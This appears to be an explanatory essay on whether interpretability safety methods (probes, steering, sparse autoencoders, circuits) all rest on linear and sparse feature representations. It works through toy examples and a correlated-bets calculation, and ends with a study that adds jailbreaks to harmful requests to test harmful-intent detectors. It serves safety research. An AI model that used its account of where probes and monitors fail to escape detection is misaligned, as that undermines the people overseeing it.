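# Do interpretability-based safety agendas all depend on linear and sparse features?

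## Feature directions, sparse features and the four methods that use them

Interpretability research studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Much of the interest in it comes from AI safety. A developer can read everything a language model writes and still not know whether it would behave the same way outside a test, or whether training has given it an objective that nobody intended. Researchers looking inside the network for answers mostly use four methods. Linear probes are small classifiers trained to detect a property from the network's internal numbers, called activations. Activation steering changes those numbers while the model runs. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) break them down into a long list of candidate concepts, often to audit a model. Circuit analysis traces which components of the network produce a given behaviour.

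Researchers working on each of the four methods often justify their tools by saying that neural networks represent concepts as directions. If the methods do depend on that idea, then most of the field's effort relies on a single assumption, even though it seems to be spread over several approaches. But researchers may cite the idea mainly because it is convenient in an introduction, and each method may work without it.

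### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long, called the activation and written h. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this text is in French".

Features would be easiest to study if each had its own number, or neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that some neurons behave like this, but that it seems rare in large language models. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe one that fires for both cats and cars. The next simplest candidate is a direction for each feature.

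Suppose an activation has only two numbers, so that every activation is a point on a sheet of paper. Let the direction (0.6, 0.8) stand for "French" and the direction (0.8, −0.6) for "question". Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. A token in a French question might carry French at strength 2 and question at strength 1, and its activation is then the sum

2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2, 1).

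Both features contribute to both numbers, so the strength of French can't be read from either number alone. Taking the dot product with each feature's direction recovers its strength exactly: (2, 1)·(0.6, 0.8) = 2 for French, and (2, 1)·(0.8, −0.6) = 1 for question.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real networks work this way. Elhage and colleagues split it into two properties. Decomposability means that we can describe an activation in terms of features that can be understood independently of each other. Linearity means that each feature i has a direction Wᵢ, and that when features are present at strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … Only the step from features to activation has to be linear, so the features themselves can be complicated, non-linear functions of the text.

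They expect this mostly because features stored along directions are easy for a network to use. Most of the computation in a layer is linear, so a neuron can pick up such a feature from the layer before it in one step, whereas a feature in some curved format would take several layers to decode. Older evidence also came from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". That evidence is patchy, because *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that the well-known GloVe embeddings scored 75% on analogies of this kind but below 30% on a larger test.

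Much also depends on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and leaned towards "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", which they admitted was slightly circular. The difficulty matters in practice. Lee and colleagues describe a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello, which Neel Nanda and others studied. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75% accurate, but probes on the same network for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. A researcher who had tried only the first pair of labels might have concluded that the representation was not linear.

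### All features or some

The claim that networks represent features as directions has a weak and a strong form, depending on how many features it covers. Smith (2024) distinguishes them in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He was a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team but was speaking only for himself in the essay. The weak form is that some or many of the features a network uses correspond to directions, and the strong form is that all or the vast majority do. Smith considered the weak form well supported but the strong form speculative, because confirming any number of directions does not establish what else the network contains.

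The difference matters for safety because one proposal, to list every feature in a model and check that none is dangerous, works only if the list can be complete. Smith worries that a network may have knowledge or goals that it never stores as a variable. For example, a chess program that picks a move by searching 200 moves deep behaves as though it knows the move is good, but it may not store the reason anywhere. This isn't a problem for someone who only wants to find one worrying feature and makes no claim about the rest.

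Smith also identifies the assumption of monosemanticity, which is that each direction has one meaning a person could understand in isolation. A network might contain a perfectly linear variable that counts the steps of some internal procedure, but nobody would recognise it from the texts on which it is active.

Researchers have since found features that do not lie along single directions (the days of the week, for instance, form a circle), so few people would now defend the strong form without qualification. Lee and colleagues complain that the weak form is almost impossible to refute, because it only claims that some features are linear, and one can always reply that the counterexample is not one of them. They propose that a claim of linearity should specify the model, layer, feature and evaluation data. This seems right, although it replaces one hypothesis with a very large number of narrower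 ones, each of which can fail independently.

### Superposition and sparsity

In the two-number example, a third feature's direction cannot be perpendicular to both of the first two. Suppose "computer code" gets the direction (−1, 0). A token that carries only code, at strength 1, then has the activation (−1, 0), and the dot products are −0.6 for French and −0.8 for question when both should be 0. This unwanted overlap is called interference. It is harmless here because a network can set negative values to zero, and commonly does so with a function called ReLU. But interference causes errors when French and code occur together. French at strength 2 plus code at strength 1 gives the activation (0.2, 1.6). The reading for French drops from 2 to 1.4, and the reading for code, which should be 1, is −0.2, which ReLU sets to 0.

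Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. This is much easier in a real network than in two dimensions, because a space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

Elhage and colleagues showed in very small networks when superposition pays. Their networks compress a list of feature strengths x into a shorter activation, h = Wx, and try to rebuild the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), with a penalty for errors that weighs important features more heavily. Without the ReLU, training in effect minimises

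Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The left-hand sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the right-hand sum grows as their directions overlap. In a purely linear network it is never worth representing more features than there are dimensions. With the ReLU, and with only one feature active at full strength, the overlap term becomes Iⱼ·ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)², so that any negative overlap costs nothing.

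How many features a network stores depends on how often they occur together. A network trained to represent five features in two dimensions kept only the two most important when all five were usually active. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

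Those percentages reflect the sparsity assumption, which is that only a few of a network's many features are active on any one input. This is plausible for language, since most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King, to take an example from Elhage and colleagues. But in their experiment they built the sparsity into artificial data, and they called it "very unclear" how far the results carry over to real networks.

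Sparsity is logically separate from linearity. A network could store every feature along a direction and have half of them active all the time. Papers do not always distinguish the two. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists them as distinct assumptions behind SAEs. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) defines the linear representation hypothesis simply as the claim that intermediate layers store features linearly, but *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes it as a prediction of sparse linear relations. Readers who see that an experiment "supported the linear representation hypothesis" therefore have to check which version it tested.

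### Probing

A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A researcher collects labelled texts, say harmful and harmless requests, records the activation h for each, and fits the weights w and the threshold b so that p comes out high for one label and low for the other. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1, the French question from before gets σ(2 − 1) = 0.73, and a question in English, with activation (0.8, −0.6), gets σ(0 − 1) = 0.27. The probe is dense when w may draw on every dimension of the activation, as it usually may.

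The intended safety use of probes is monitoring. A probe takes very little compute to run beside the model, and it could flag deception or attempts to get dangerous instructions even when the text looks innocent. However, its developers must know in advance what to look for and have examples of it.

### Steering

To steer, one replaces the activation h with

h + αv,

where v is the steering vector and α sets how hard to push. A common way to get v is to run the model on contrasting prompts, honest and dishonest ones for example, and subtract one average activation from the other. In the toy case, adding 3 × (0.8, −0.6) to (2, 1) gives (4.4, −0.8). The strength of "question" rises from 1 to 4 and "French" stays at 2, because the two are perpendicular.

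*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) combined this with reading activations in a single safety programme covering honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Increasing the model's honesty, without labelled data, raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over the unmodified model. The hope is to control concepts directly, whereas retraining or filtering works on particular outputs.

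Steering is closely connected to probing. If w·h measures a feature, adding αw to h increases the measurement by α‖w‖², whatever h was. This follows from algebra alone, but whether the change affects the rest of the network is an empirical question, and Lee and colleagues treat it as a separate claim.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe or a steering vector starts from a concept that a person has chosen. An SAE starts from activations without labels and returns a dictionary of directions, which people then try to interpret. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual form. An encoder turns the activation into a longer list of numbers,

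f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc),

and a decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation,

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Each entry of f is a latent, and the corresponding column of W_dec is its direction. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁, a reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses this loss, with α in place of λ. The penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute values in f, and it pushes most of them to zero. A variant described in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest latents.

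The idea is older than language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces it to neuroscientists who broke natural images into sparse components and found that these resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. Earlier algorithms ran a new search to find the sparse code for each data point, which is too slow for a language model. The encoder of an SAE replaces that search with a single pass.

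The three toy directions make a small dictionary: French (0.6, 0.8), question (0.8, −0.6) and code (−1, 0). The encoder uses the same three directions, and each latent has a bias of −0.1. The decoder has no bias, and the activation is (1.25, 1.5).

| Latent | Dot product with (1.25, 1.5) | After the bias of −0.1 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.95 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| question | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
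| code | −1.25 | −1.35 | 0 |

Only French has a nonzero coefficient, 1.85. The reconstruction is 1.85 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.11, 1.48), which misses the activation by (0.14, 0.02), a squared error of 0.02. With λ = 0.2, the total loss is 0.02 + 0.2 × 1.85 = 0.39.

Combining 1.95 of French with 0.10 of question gives exactly (1.25, 1.5). The error of this reconstruction is 0, but its penalty is 0.2 × 2.05 = 0.41, so the imperfect reconstruction with one latent has the lower total loss. If the researcher had set λ to 0.05, the loss would have been about 0.113 for the imperfect reconstruction and 0.103 for the perfect one, so the perfect one would have won. Whether this SAE detects a faint trace of a question in the activation therefore depends on the researcher's choice of λ. A dense probe on the same activation could still use the 0.10 of question.

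*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that an SAE's output reflects the SAE's own assumptions as well as the network under study. In Smith's example, a network represents coloured shapes with three colour directions and three shape directions. An SAE with spare capacity may learn nine latents, one for each combination such as "red circle", although the network uses only six directions. Sparsity alone therefore does not establish whether a latent matches a feature of the model.

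Safety researchers hope to use latents to audit a model for problems that nobody thought to look for. In 2024 an Anthropic team reported latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, sycophancy, security vulnerabilities and the Golden Gate Bridge. When the team increased the activation of the Golden Gate Bridge latent, the model's answers drifted towards the bridge, so a latent can also serve as a steering vector.

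### Circuits

Circuit analysis treats the model as a graph, in which the nodes are components and the edges are the paths from one component's output to another's input. A circuit is a subset of nodes and edges that explains a behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by disabling everything else and checking whether the behaviour remains. They have found circuits for modest skills, such as working out which of two people in a sentence receives a gift. Bereska and Gavves describe the larger ambition as specifying the network's computation as explicitly as pseudocode. This would help safety researchers see how a model arrived at a decision, and perhaps whether the same mechanism would produce something harmful in other situations.

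The nodes can be parts that the architecture supplies, such as neurons, or learned features, in which case any flaws in the dictionary carry over to the circuit. Suppose a neuron in the next layer of the toy network detects French questions. Its input weights could be (1.4, 0.2), the sum of the French and question directions, with a bias of −2. On the activation (2, 1) it computes 3 − 2 = 1 and fires. The circuit has two features, one neuron and two edges, each of weight 1. But the code direction has a dot product of −1.4 with the input weights, which adds a third edge. This edge is stronger than the two that matter, and it exists only because three directions share two dimensions.

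Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study connections of this kind in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. Current methods try to explain one output on one example, and the paper treats these connections as a central obstacle to describing circuits that hold across inputs. Superposition is therefore a problem for circuit analysis too, even though circuits are claims about computation, not storage.

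### How often the hypothesis serves as a reason

Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis". They found three stray results from before 2022, including a 1976 psychology paper about how people picture numbers on a line. Two papers used the phrase in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025, up to December.

They also sorted a selection of these papers by how they use the hypothesis. The largest of their eight classes by far, with 38 papers, is "methodological assumption", in which papers use the hypothesis to justify a linear tool such as a probe, an SAE or a steering vector. Eleven papers offer supporting examples, six offer counterexamples, and two set up a statistical test (a paper can appear in more than one class). The selection is not a random sample of the 612, so the 38 should not be converted into a percentage.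 The count also leaves out the many probing papers that never mention the hypothesis. Still, papers that name the hypothesis invoke it far more often than they check it.

### One theory, or a shared vocabulary

On one view, this pattern of citation reflects a real dependence. Every formula above contains a direction: w in the probe, v in steering, the decoder columns of the SAE, and the nodes of any circuit built from learned features. If the concepts that matter for safety were stored in some other format, a probe would detect only something correlated with the concept, a steering vector would shift a mixture of concepts, and an SAE's dictionary would list fragments of the concept. The four methods would then fail in the same models for the same reason, probably without warning, since each had seemed to confirm the others. Smith, who worked on SAEs, observed that a large share of the field's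 talent and money had gone into finding linear features, and asked colleagues to be clear about "the exact bet we are making".

Others can answer that the methods have little in common beyond a shared term. A probe for deception needs one property to be readable in one layer of one model, which a researcher can test directly. Smith thinks that even SAEs need only the weak form of the hypothesis plus superposition; the promise of a complete catalogue needs the strong form. Zou and colleagues presented their work as an alternative to circuit analysis. They doubted that circuits could ever fully explain a neural network, so the failure of circuit analysis would, if anything, have supported their view. Despite their criticism, Lee and colleagues also say that if the hypothesis proves false for some model, layer and feature, the empirical findings of papers that relied on it remain valid as observations.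 For example, a detector would still have caught 95 of 100 test cases, although the argument for choosing a linear tool would be weaker.

That last reply is partly right, but a safety monitor has to work on cases that nobody has tested, and the theory was supposed to justify confidence in those cases. The evidence for the theory also comes largely from the methods themselves. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites the successes of linear probes, steering and SAEs as support for the weak form. If SAEs failed, one of those three pieces of evidence would be lost, but probes and steering would be threatened only if the cause were a lack of linear structure. An SAE can also fail because the features are not sparse, or because training settled on the wrong dictionary.

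## What each method needs to be true, and how to count programmes that share a premise

If SAEs fail, probes may also fail, depending on which assumptions the two methods share. The statement "networks represent concepts as directions" is too vague to identify those assumptions, because it combines several claims that can be true or false separately.

### Three forms of the hypothesis

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separate three versions of the claim that models represent concepts linearly. The subspace form holds if all pairs of words that differ only in a given concept differ in the same direction, so that "queen" minus "king" points the same way as "woman" minus "man". The measurement form holds if a linear probe can read the probability of the concept from the activation. The intervention form holds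 if adding a vector to the activation changes the concept without changing others. Probing needs the measurement form and steering needs the intervention form, so a proof that the three forms are equivalent would show that the two methods rest on the same premise.

Park and colleagues give such a proof for the last step of a language model. At that point the model has a final activation h for the text so far and an output vector u for each word in its vocabulary, and the probability of a word is proportional to exp(h·u). If the next word must be either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are

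log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h·(u_queen − u_king).

So the difference between the two output vectors already works as a probe for gender. If the subspace form holds, all such differences are positive multiples of one direction g, and h·g measures gender for every pair.

A steering vector that changes only one concept usually differs from the direction that measures that concept. Suppose French keeps its direction from the earlier example, (0.6, 0.8), and "female" has the direction (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the reading for "female" by 1, but it also raises the reading for French by 0.6, so the model becomes more likely to answer in French. Adding (0.8, −0.6) raises the reading for "female" by 0.8 and doesn't change the reading for French. This vector is 37 degrees away from the direction that measures "female".

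The two coincide under a different way of measuring angles. An inner product, such as the ordinary dot product, is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. Park and colleagues look for a "causal inner product", under which any two concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular. It has the form g·Mg′ for some matrix M, and they prove that Mg is then the steering vector for the concept that g measures. In the example, M has the rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125). It turns (1, 0) into (1, −0.75), which has the same direction as (0.8, −0.6).

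The proof requires each concept to have enough independent companions to span the whole space. It also requires an M, which training does not determine, because stretching all the output vectors and applying a compensating stretch to the activations leaves every prediction unchanged. Park and colleagues estimate M from the spread of the output vectors. They assume that knowing whether a word picked at random from the vocabulary is French does little to help predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. Even then, one free number per dimension remains, and they acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing these numbers.

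They tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and found a common direction for all but one, the relation between a thing and its part. When they added the gender vector to the activation for "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, and at the highest strength "king" dropped out of the top five. The perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they first seemed, because later work cited by Lee and colleagues found that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions.

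The larger limitation is that the formula exp(h·u) applies only to the final layer. Park and colleagues say they do not address intermediate layers, but Lee and colleagues note that probes and steering tend to work best there. Developers therefore can't cite the theorem as a reason to expect that a good probe in an intermediate layer will also steer the model.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain why this expectation is risky at any layer. Suppose we halve the unit for the first number of an activation, so that its value doubles. To keep the same effect as before, we must double the first entry of a steering vector but halve the first weight of a probe, so (1, 1) becomes (2, 1) for the steering vector and (0.5, 1) for the probe. Researchers often treat the two as the same kind of object because a computer stores both as lists of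 the same length. Yao and colleagues argue that comparing their angles already requires choosing a geometry, and that using probe weights as a steering vector also requires a fixed scale.

One of Yao and colleagues' examples is a well-known study by Arditi and colleagues of why models refuse harmful requests. That team computed one vector, the difference between two average activations, and used it in two ways. They added it to activations, which depends on its length, and they removed the activations' component along it, which depends only on its direction. Both interventions worked, and the team reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept each result but consider the combined conclusion stronger than either experiment supports.

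A developer could reply that her trained network's geometry is a fact about the thing she wants to monitor. Yao and colleagues agree, but they would attribute the finding only to that training run until someone has repeated it on others. This restriction matters little for a monitor on one deployed model, but it matters more if the developer wants to argue that next year's model will have the same structure.

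### Readable features and used features

Lee and colleagues distinguish between features that are readable and features that are used, a distinction that applies to every layer. A feature is readable if some linear function of the activation predicts it within a stated error on a stated dataset. It is used if changing that representation changes the model's output as a change in the feature itself would. A probe tests only whether the feature is readable. A probe for French can be accurate even if the model computes the language of a text in one layer and then ignores the result.

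A monitor can often work even if the model doesn't use the feature being monitored. If a probe reliably flags requests for help with a weapon, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the same direction when it writes its answer. But a trained probe may also detect whatever happened to accompany the feature in its training data. Park and colleagues give the example of French texts that are mostly about men, from which a probe for French would partly learn to detect men. On new data with a different mix, such a probe would make mistakes even if the network represented both concepts linearly.

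Steering needs a direction to affect the model's behaviour. A probe's accuracy can't establish that effect, and researchers have measured how much the two differ. Steering doesn't require the model to use the direction in its ordinary operation, because a large enough push may produce the desired behaviour through a mechanism the model rarely uses otherwise. Successful steering is therefore good evidence that a vector controls something, but weaker evidence about how the model normally produces the behaviour.

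### Storing features linearly and reading them linearly

Elhage and colleagues argued that linear representations make features easy for the next layer to read. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that linear representation alone does not guarantee this. They call a representation linear if the activation h is a weighted sum of feature directions. For the features to be linearly accessible, each feature i must also have a reading direction rᵢ whose dot product with h is within a small error ε of the feature's strength xᵢ.

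The three toy directions from before show how a non-linear method can recover linearly stored features that dot products misread. French at strength 2 plus code at strength 1 gave the activation (0.2, 1.6), and the dot products misread the strengths as 1.4 and −0.2. Suppose we know that strengths are never negative, and search for the combination of French (0.6, 0.8), question (0.8, −0.6) and code (−1, 0) that produces (0.2, 1.6) with the smallest total strength. This search gives the correct strengths, French at 2 and code at 1.

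Garg, Kleinberg and Peng then ask how many neurons d a layer needs to hold m features when at most k of them are active at once. For non-linear decoding the answer comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that reconstructs sparse signals from few measurements. It is enough for d to be of the order of

k log(m/k).

For linear decoding they prove that an order of

k² log m

is enough, and that d must be at least of the order of

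(k² / log k) log(m/k).

The square comes from accumulated interference. When k features are active, up to k − 1 of them interfere with the reading of any given feature. Keeping the total interference below ε requires each pair of directions to overlap by no more than about ε/k. Fitting m directions with overlaps of at most μ takes about (log m)/μ² dimensions, which becomes k²(log m)/ε² when μ = ε/k.

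The lower bound rules out any large gain from choosing reading directions that differ from the storage directions. If d is too small, some reading direction overlaps by more than ε/k with at least 2k other features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so the error exceeds ε on a text where those k features are all fully active.

The bounds don't specify the constants, so we can't use them to calculate how many features a particular model holds, but they show how the requirement grows. With a million features, increasing the number of active features from 10 to 100 multiplies the expression for non-linear decoding by 8 and the lower bound for linear decoding by 40.

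Even with linear decoding, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, which is encouraging for superposition. The result is less encouraging for SAEs, whose encoders compute each latent with a dot product, a bias and a ReLU. The paper proves that for features that are either on or off, adding a bias and such an activation function does not substantially relax the requirement. A network could therefore store all its features along directions, with few active at a time, and still have too many active for an SAE's encoder to separate. The slower search algorithms that SAEs replaced might succeed on the same activations.

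This result largely does not apply to a probe for one property, because the theorem requires every feature to be readable on every permitted combination of k features. A network could keep one important feature well separated and crowd the rest together, and a probe for that feature would still work well.

The paper also proves that a feature's storage direction and its reading direction can be almost perpendicular while every feature remains readable. The construction adds one long vector to all the storage directions and a second long vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to all the reading directions. The features then appear to point almost the same way. If all the vectors must have a length close to 1, each feature has essentially one direction. Real SAEs learn different encoder and decoder weights for the same latent, and researchers have been unsure which of the two is the feature's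 "true" direction. On this account a feature has both, and someone who wants to steer should add the storage direction.

### What each method needs

These distinctions let us list each method's requirements separately. Circuit analysis has two rows because its requirements depend on whether the researcher builds the circuit from parts of the architecture or from a learned dictionary.

| Method | Linear structure it needs | Needs sparse features? | Other requirements |
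|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One labelled property is linearly readable in one layer | No | Labels that isolate the property, and a readout that still works on new data |
| Steering | Adding one direction changes behaviour as intended | No | Tolerable side effects on other behaviour |
| SAE used for auditing | The features that matter lie along directions, and a linear encoder can read them | Yes | A near-complete dictionary, training that finds it, and latents that people can interpret |
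| Circuit of learned features | The same as for an SAE | Yes | Connections that reflect the model's own computation |
| Circuit of built-in components | None | No | A behaviour that depends on a manageable number of components |

The methods in the first two rows need less to be true than the literature often suggests. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of steering and related techniques, describes the whole approach as built on the linear representation hypothesis. But a steering vector for honesty would work just as well if the model stored the days of the week in a circle. Steering relies on a local fact about one direction, one layer and one kind of behaviour, which a researcher can check by steering.

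When a linear probe fails, the information may also still be there in another format. Lee and colleagues describe experiments in several languages in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes. A monitoring programme could therefore switch to a small non-linear classifier after a linear probe fails, but it would have to ensure that the classifier wasn't powerful enough to learn the task by itself.

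SAEs have no such easy substitute for sparsity. Yao and colleagues point out that mixing an SAE's latents and undoing the mixing in the decoder leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Reconstruction alone therefore gives no reason to prefer one set of latents to another. Once we add a penalty on each latent separately, the only changes that never affect the penalty are reordering the latents and flipping their signs. The sparsity penalty therefore selects some directions over others as candidate features. If the network's real features are dense, the SAE will still return a sparse dictionary, but we would have little reason to expect its entries to match those features.

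Only an auditor who finds nothing, and wants to conclude that there is nothing to find, needs the near-complete dictionary.

Different discoveries would therefore affect different rows. Evidence that safety-relevant features are dense would undermine SAEs and circuits of learned features, but not the other three rows. Evidence that deception has no linear trace in any layer would also undermine probes for deception, and probably steering. Neither finding would undermine circuits of built-in components, but these would fail if the behaviour depended on thousands of components at once.

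### Counting bets

Overlapping requirements matter most to someone who hopes that at least one method will work. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, study this for defence in depth, which means using several protections so that safety does not depend on any one of them. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they fail in exactly the same circumstances, the chance is 0.1, the same as with one technique.

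Dung and Mai group representation engineering and SAEs together as interpretability-based techniques. They say these techniques might fail if important behaviours are not linked to stable internal representations. This condition is broader than a failure of linearity, because non-linear probes would fail too.

Real programmes lie somewhere between the two extremes, and a standard calculation gives a scale. Let there be n programmes, and let each count as 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose that every outcome has the same variance σ² and that every pair of outcomes has the same correlation ρ. The share of programmes that succeed is the average of the n outcomes. Its variance contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², so

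Var(average) = (1/n²)[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With m independent programmes the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of bets,

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For four programmes, m is 4 when ρ = 0, 1.6 when ρ = 0.5, and 1 when ρ = 1. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ. When ρ = 0.25, even a hundred programmes amount to fewer than four independent ones, so at some point finding a less correlated programme becomes more useful than funding another similar one.

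Programmes that share a premise have correlated outcomes because their chances of success all rise or fall with whether the premise is true. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the premise "the concepts that matter for safety are linear" holds with probability 0.7. Each of four programmes succeeds with probability 0.5 if the premise holds and 0.1 if it does not, and their outcomes are independent once we know whether it holds.

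Each programme then succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38, and the variance is 0.38 × 0.62 = 0.2356. Two given programmes both succeed with probability 0.7 × 0.5² + 0.3 × 0.1² = 0.178. If the programmes were independent, this would be 0.38² = 0.1444. The difference, 0.0336, is the covariance, and dividing it by the variance gives ρ ≈ 0.14. The effective number is 4/(1 + 3 × 0.14) ≈ 2.8.

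The probability that all four programmes fail is 0.7 × 0.5⁴ + 0.3 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.24. If they were independent, with the same individual chances, it would be 0.62⁴ ≈ 0.15. The shared premise raises the risk of total failure by more than half, even though the four programmes still count as nearly three independent programmes.

The next table keeps the premise at 0.7 and varies how strongly it controls the outcomes.

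| Success if the premise holds | Success if it fails | ρ | Effective number | Chance that all four fail | The same under independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 2.8 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.23 | 2.4 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.73 | 1.3 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

In the third row no programme can succeed without the premise, and the effective number is still 2.4. Even when the premise holds, each programme has a 50% chance of failing for reasons of its own, and those failures are independent. To see the general rule, write q for the probability of the premise, a for the chance of success if it holds and b for the chance if it does not. The variance of one outcome splits into two parts:

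q·a(1 − a) + (1 − q)·b(1 − b) + q(1 − q)(a − b)².

The last term is the covariance, and the first two are the uncertainty that remains once we know whether the premise is true. The correlation is 1 only if the first two terms are zero, so a and b must each be 0 or 1. If the premise helps, a must be 1 and b must be 0. The four programmes therefore amount to a single bet only if the premise alone determines whether each one succeeds.

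So the four programmes could all depend on linear representations and still not be a single bet. Anyone arguing that they are has to show that little else could make them fail. That is hard to believe of SAEs, which also need sparsity, a good dictionary and successful training.

The same example indicates how much one failure should lower our confidence in the others. If one of the four programmes fails, the probability of the premise drops from 0.70 to 0.56, and the chance that another programme succeeds drops from 0.38 to 0.33. If the failed programme was instead an SAE programme whose additional requirements had halved its chances from the start, to 0.25 with the premise and 0.05 without it, its failure is less surprising and so is weaker evidence against the premise. The chance that a probing programme succeeds then drops only to 0.36. If all four of the original programmes fail, the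 probability that the premise is false rises from 0.30 to 0.82.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, the premise is a single statement that is either true or false for all programmes. But the table of requirements lists several premises, and even linear readability can hold for one feature and fail for another. The claim that a probe for harmful requests depends on may be true even if the one behind a steering vector for honesty in the same network is false.

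Equal correlations are also unrealistic. An SAE programme and a programme that builds circuits from learned features share almost all their requirements, while a probe and a circuit of attention heads share very few. If the variances are equal, the formula still works with the average correlation over all pairs. For example, if one pair among four programmes has a correlation of 0.6 and the other five pairs have 0.1, the average is 0.18 and the effective number is about 2.6. But a funder who backed only the pair with the 0.6 correlation would have an effective number of 1.25.

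The programmes could also fail together for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques against seven general ways of failing, including developers' unwillingness to sacrifice performance for safety and sudden jumps in AI capabilities. Either could make all four interpretability programmes fail even if every concept were perfectly linear, so the effective number computed from one shared premise alone is probably too high. But programmes also learn from each other. If SAEs disappoint and their developers switch to building probes, one programme's failure improves another's prospects, which lowers the correlation.

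Success also comes in degrees, and different programmes' successes are not interchangeable. A probe that reliably detects requests for bomb-making instructions would be a success for the probing programme, but it would not replace an audit that can find an objective nobody thought to look for. A portfolio could therefore contain three programmes that work, with only one addressing the problem that turns out to matter.

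Counting how many of four programmes have succeeded can't give an estimate of ρ either, because each programme has only one outcome. Comparisons on the same activations are more informative. If an SAE misses a concept that a dense probe detects in the same layer of the same model, the miss can't be due to a lack of linear structure, so it should count against the SAE's other requirements. If both miss it, the shared premise may be false, though poor labels or a badly chosen layer could produce the same result.

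## Detecting harmful intent: linear probes succeed where sparse autoencoders fall short

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAEs and dense probes on the same activations. Smith had questioned the strong feature hypothesis a year earlier. The team had put a lot of work into SAEs but had no list of a model's true features to check them against, so they tested them on a practical task instead. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, SAEs should already help with something easier. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests to a chatbot.

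They expected a dense probe to do better than an SAE on data that resembled the probe's training data, because a probe learns from labels and an SAE does not. They thought the SAE might do better on unfamiliar data. A dense probe can rely on any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless training texts, such as punctuation, and it fails when that difference disappears. A classifier restricted to a few latents with recognisable meanings should be less prone to this.

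### The harmful-intent test

The team used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. The harmful training requests came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks to harmful requests. A jailbreak is text meant to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The label stayed "harmful" whether or not the jailbreak worked. The team also turned harmful texts into harmless requests, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

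The training set had 4,046 examples. The out-of-distribution set had 3,850 examples from other sources, with two jailbreaks and two harmless disguises that did not appear in training. One of these disguises asked the model to repeat a text in capital letters. A probe that had only learned to spot alarming words would wrongly flag this request.

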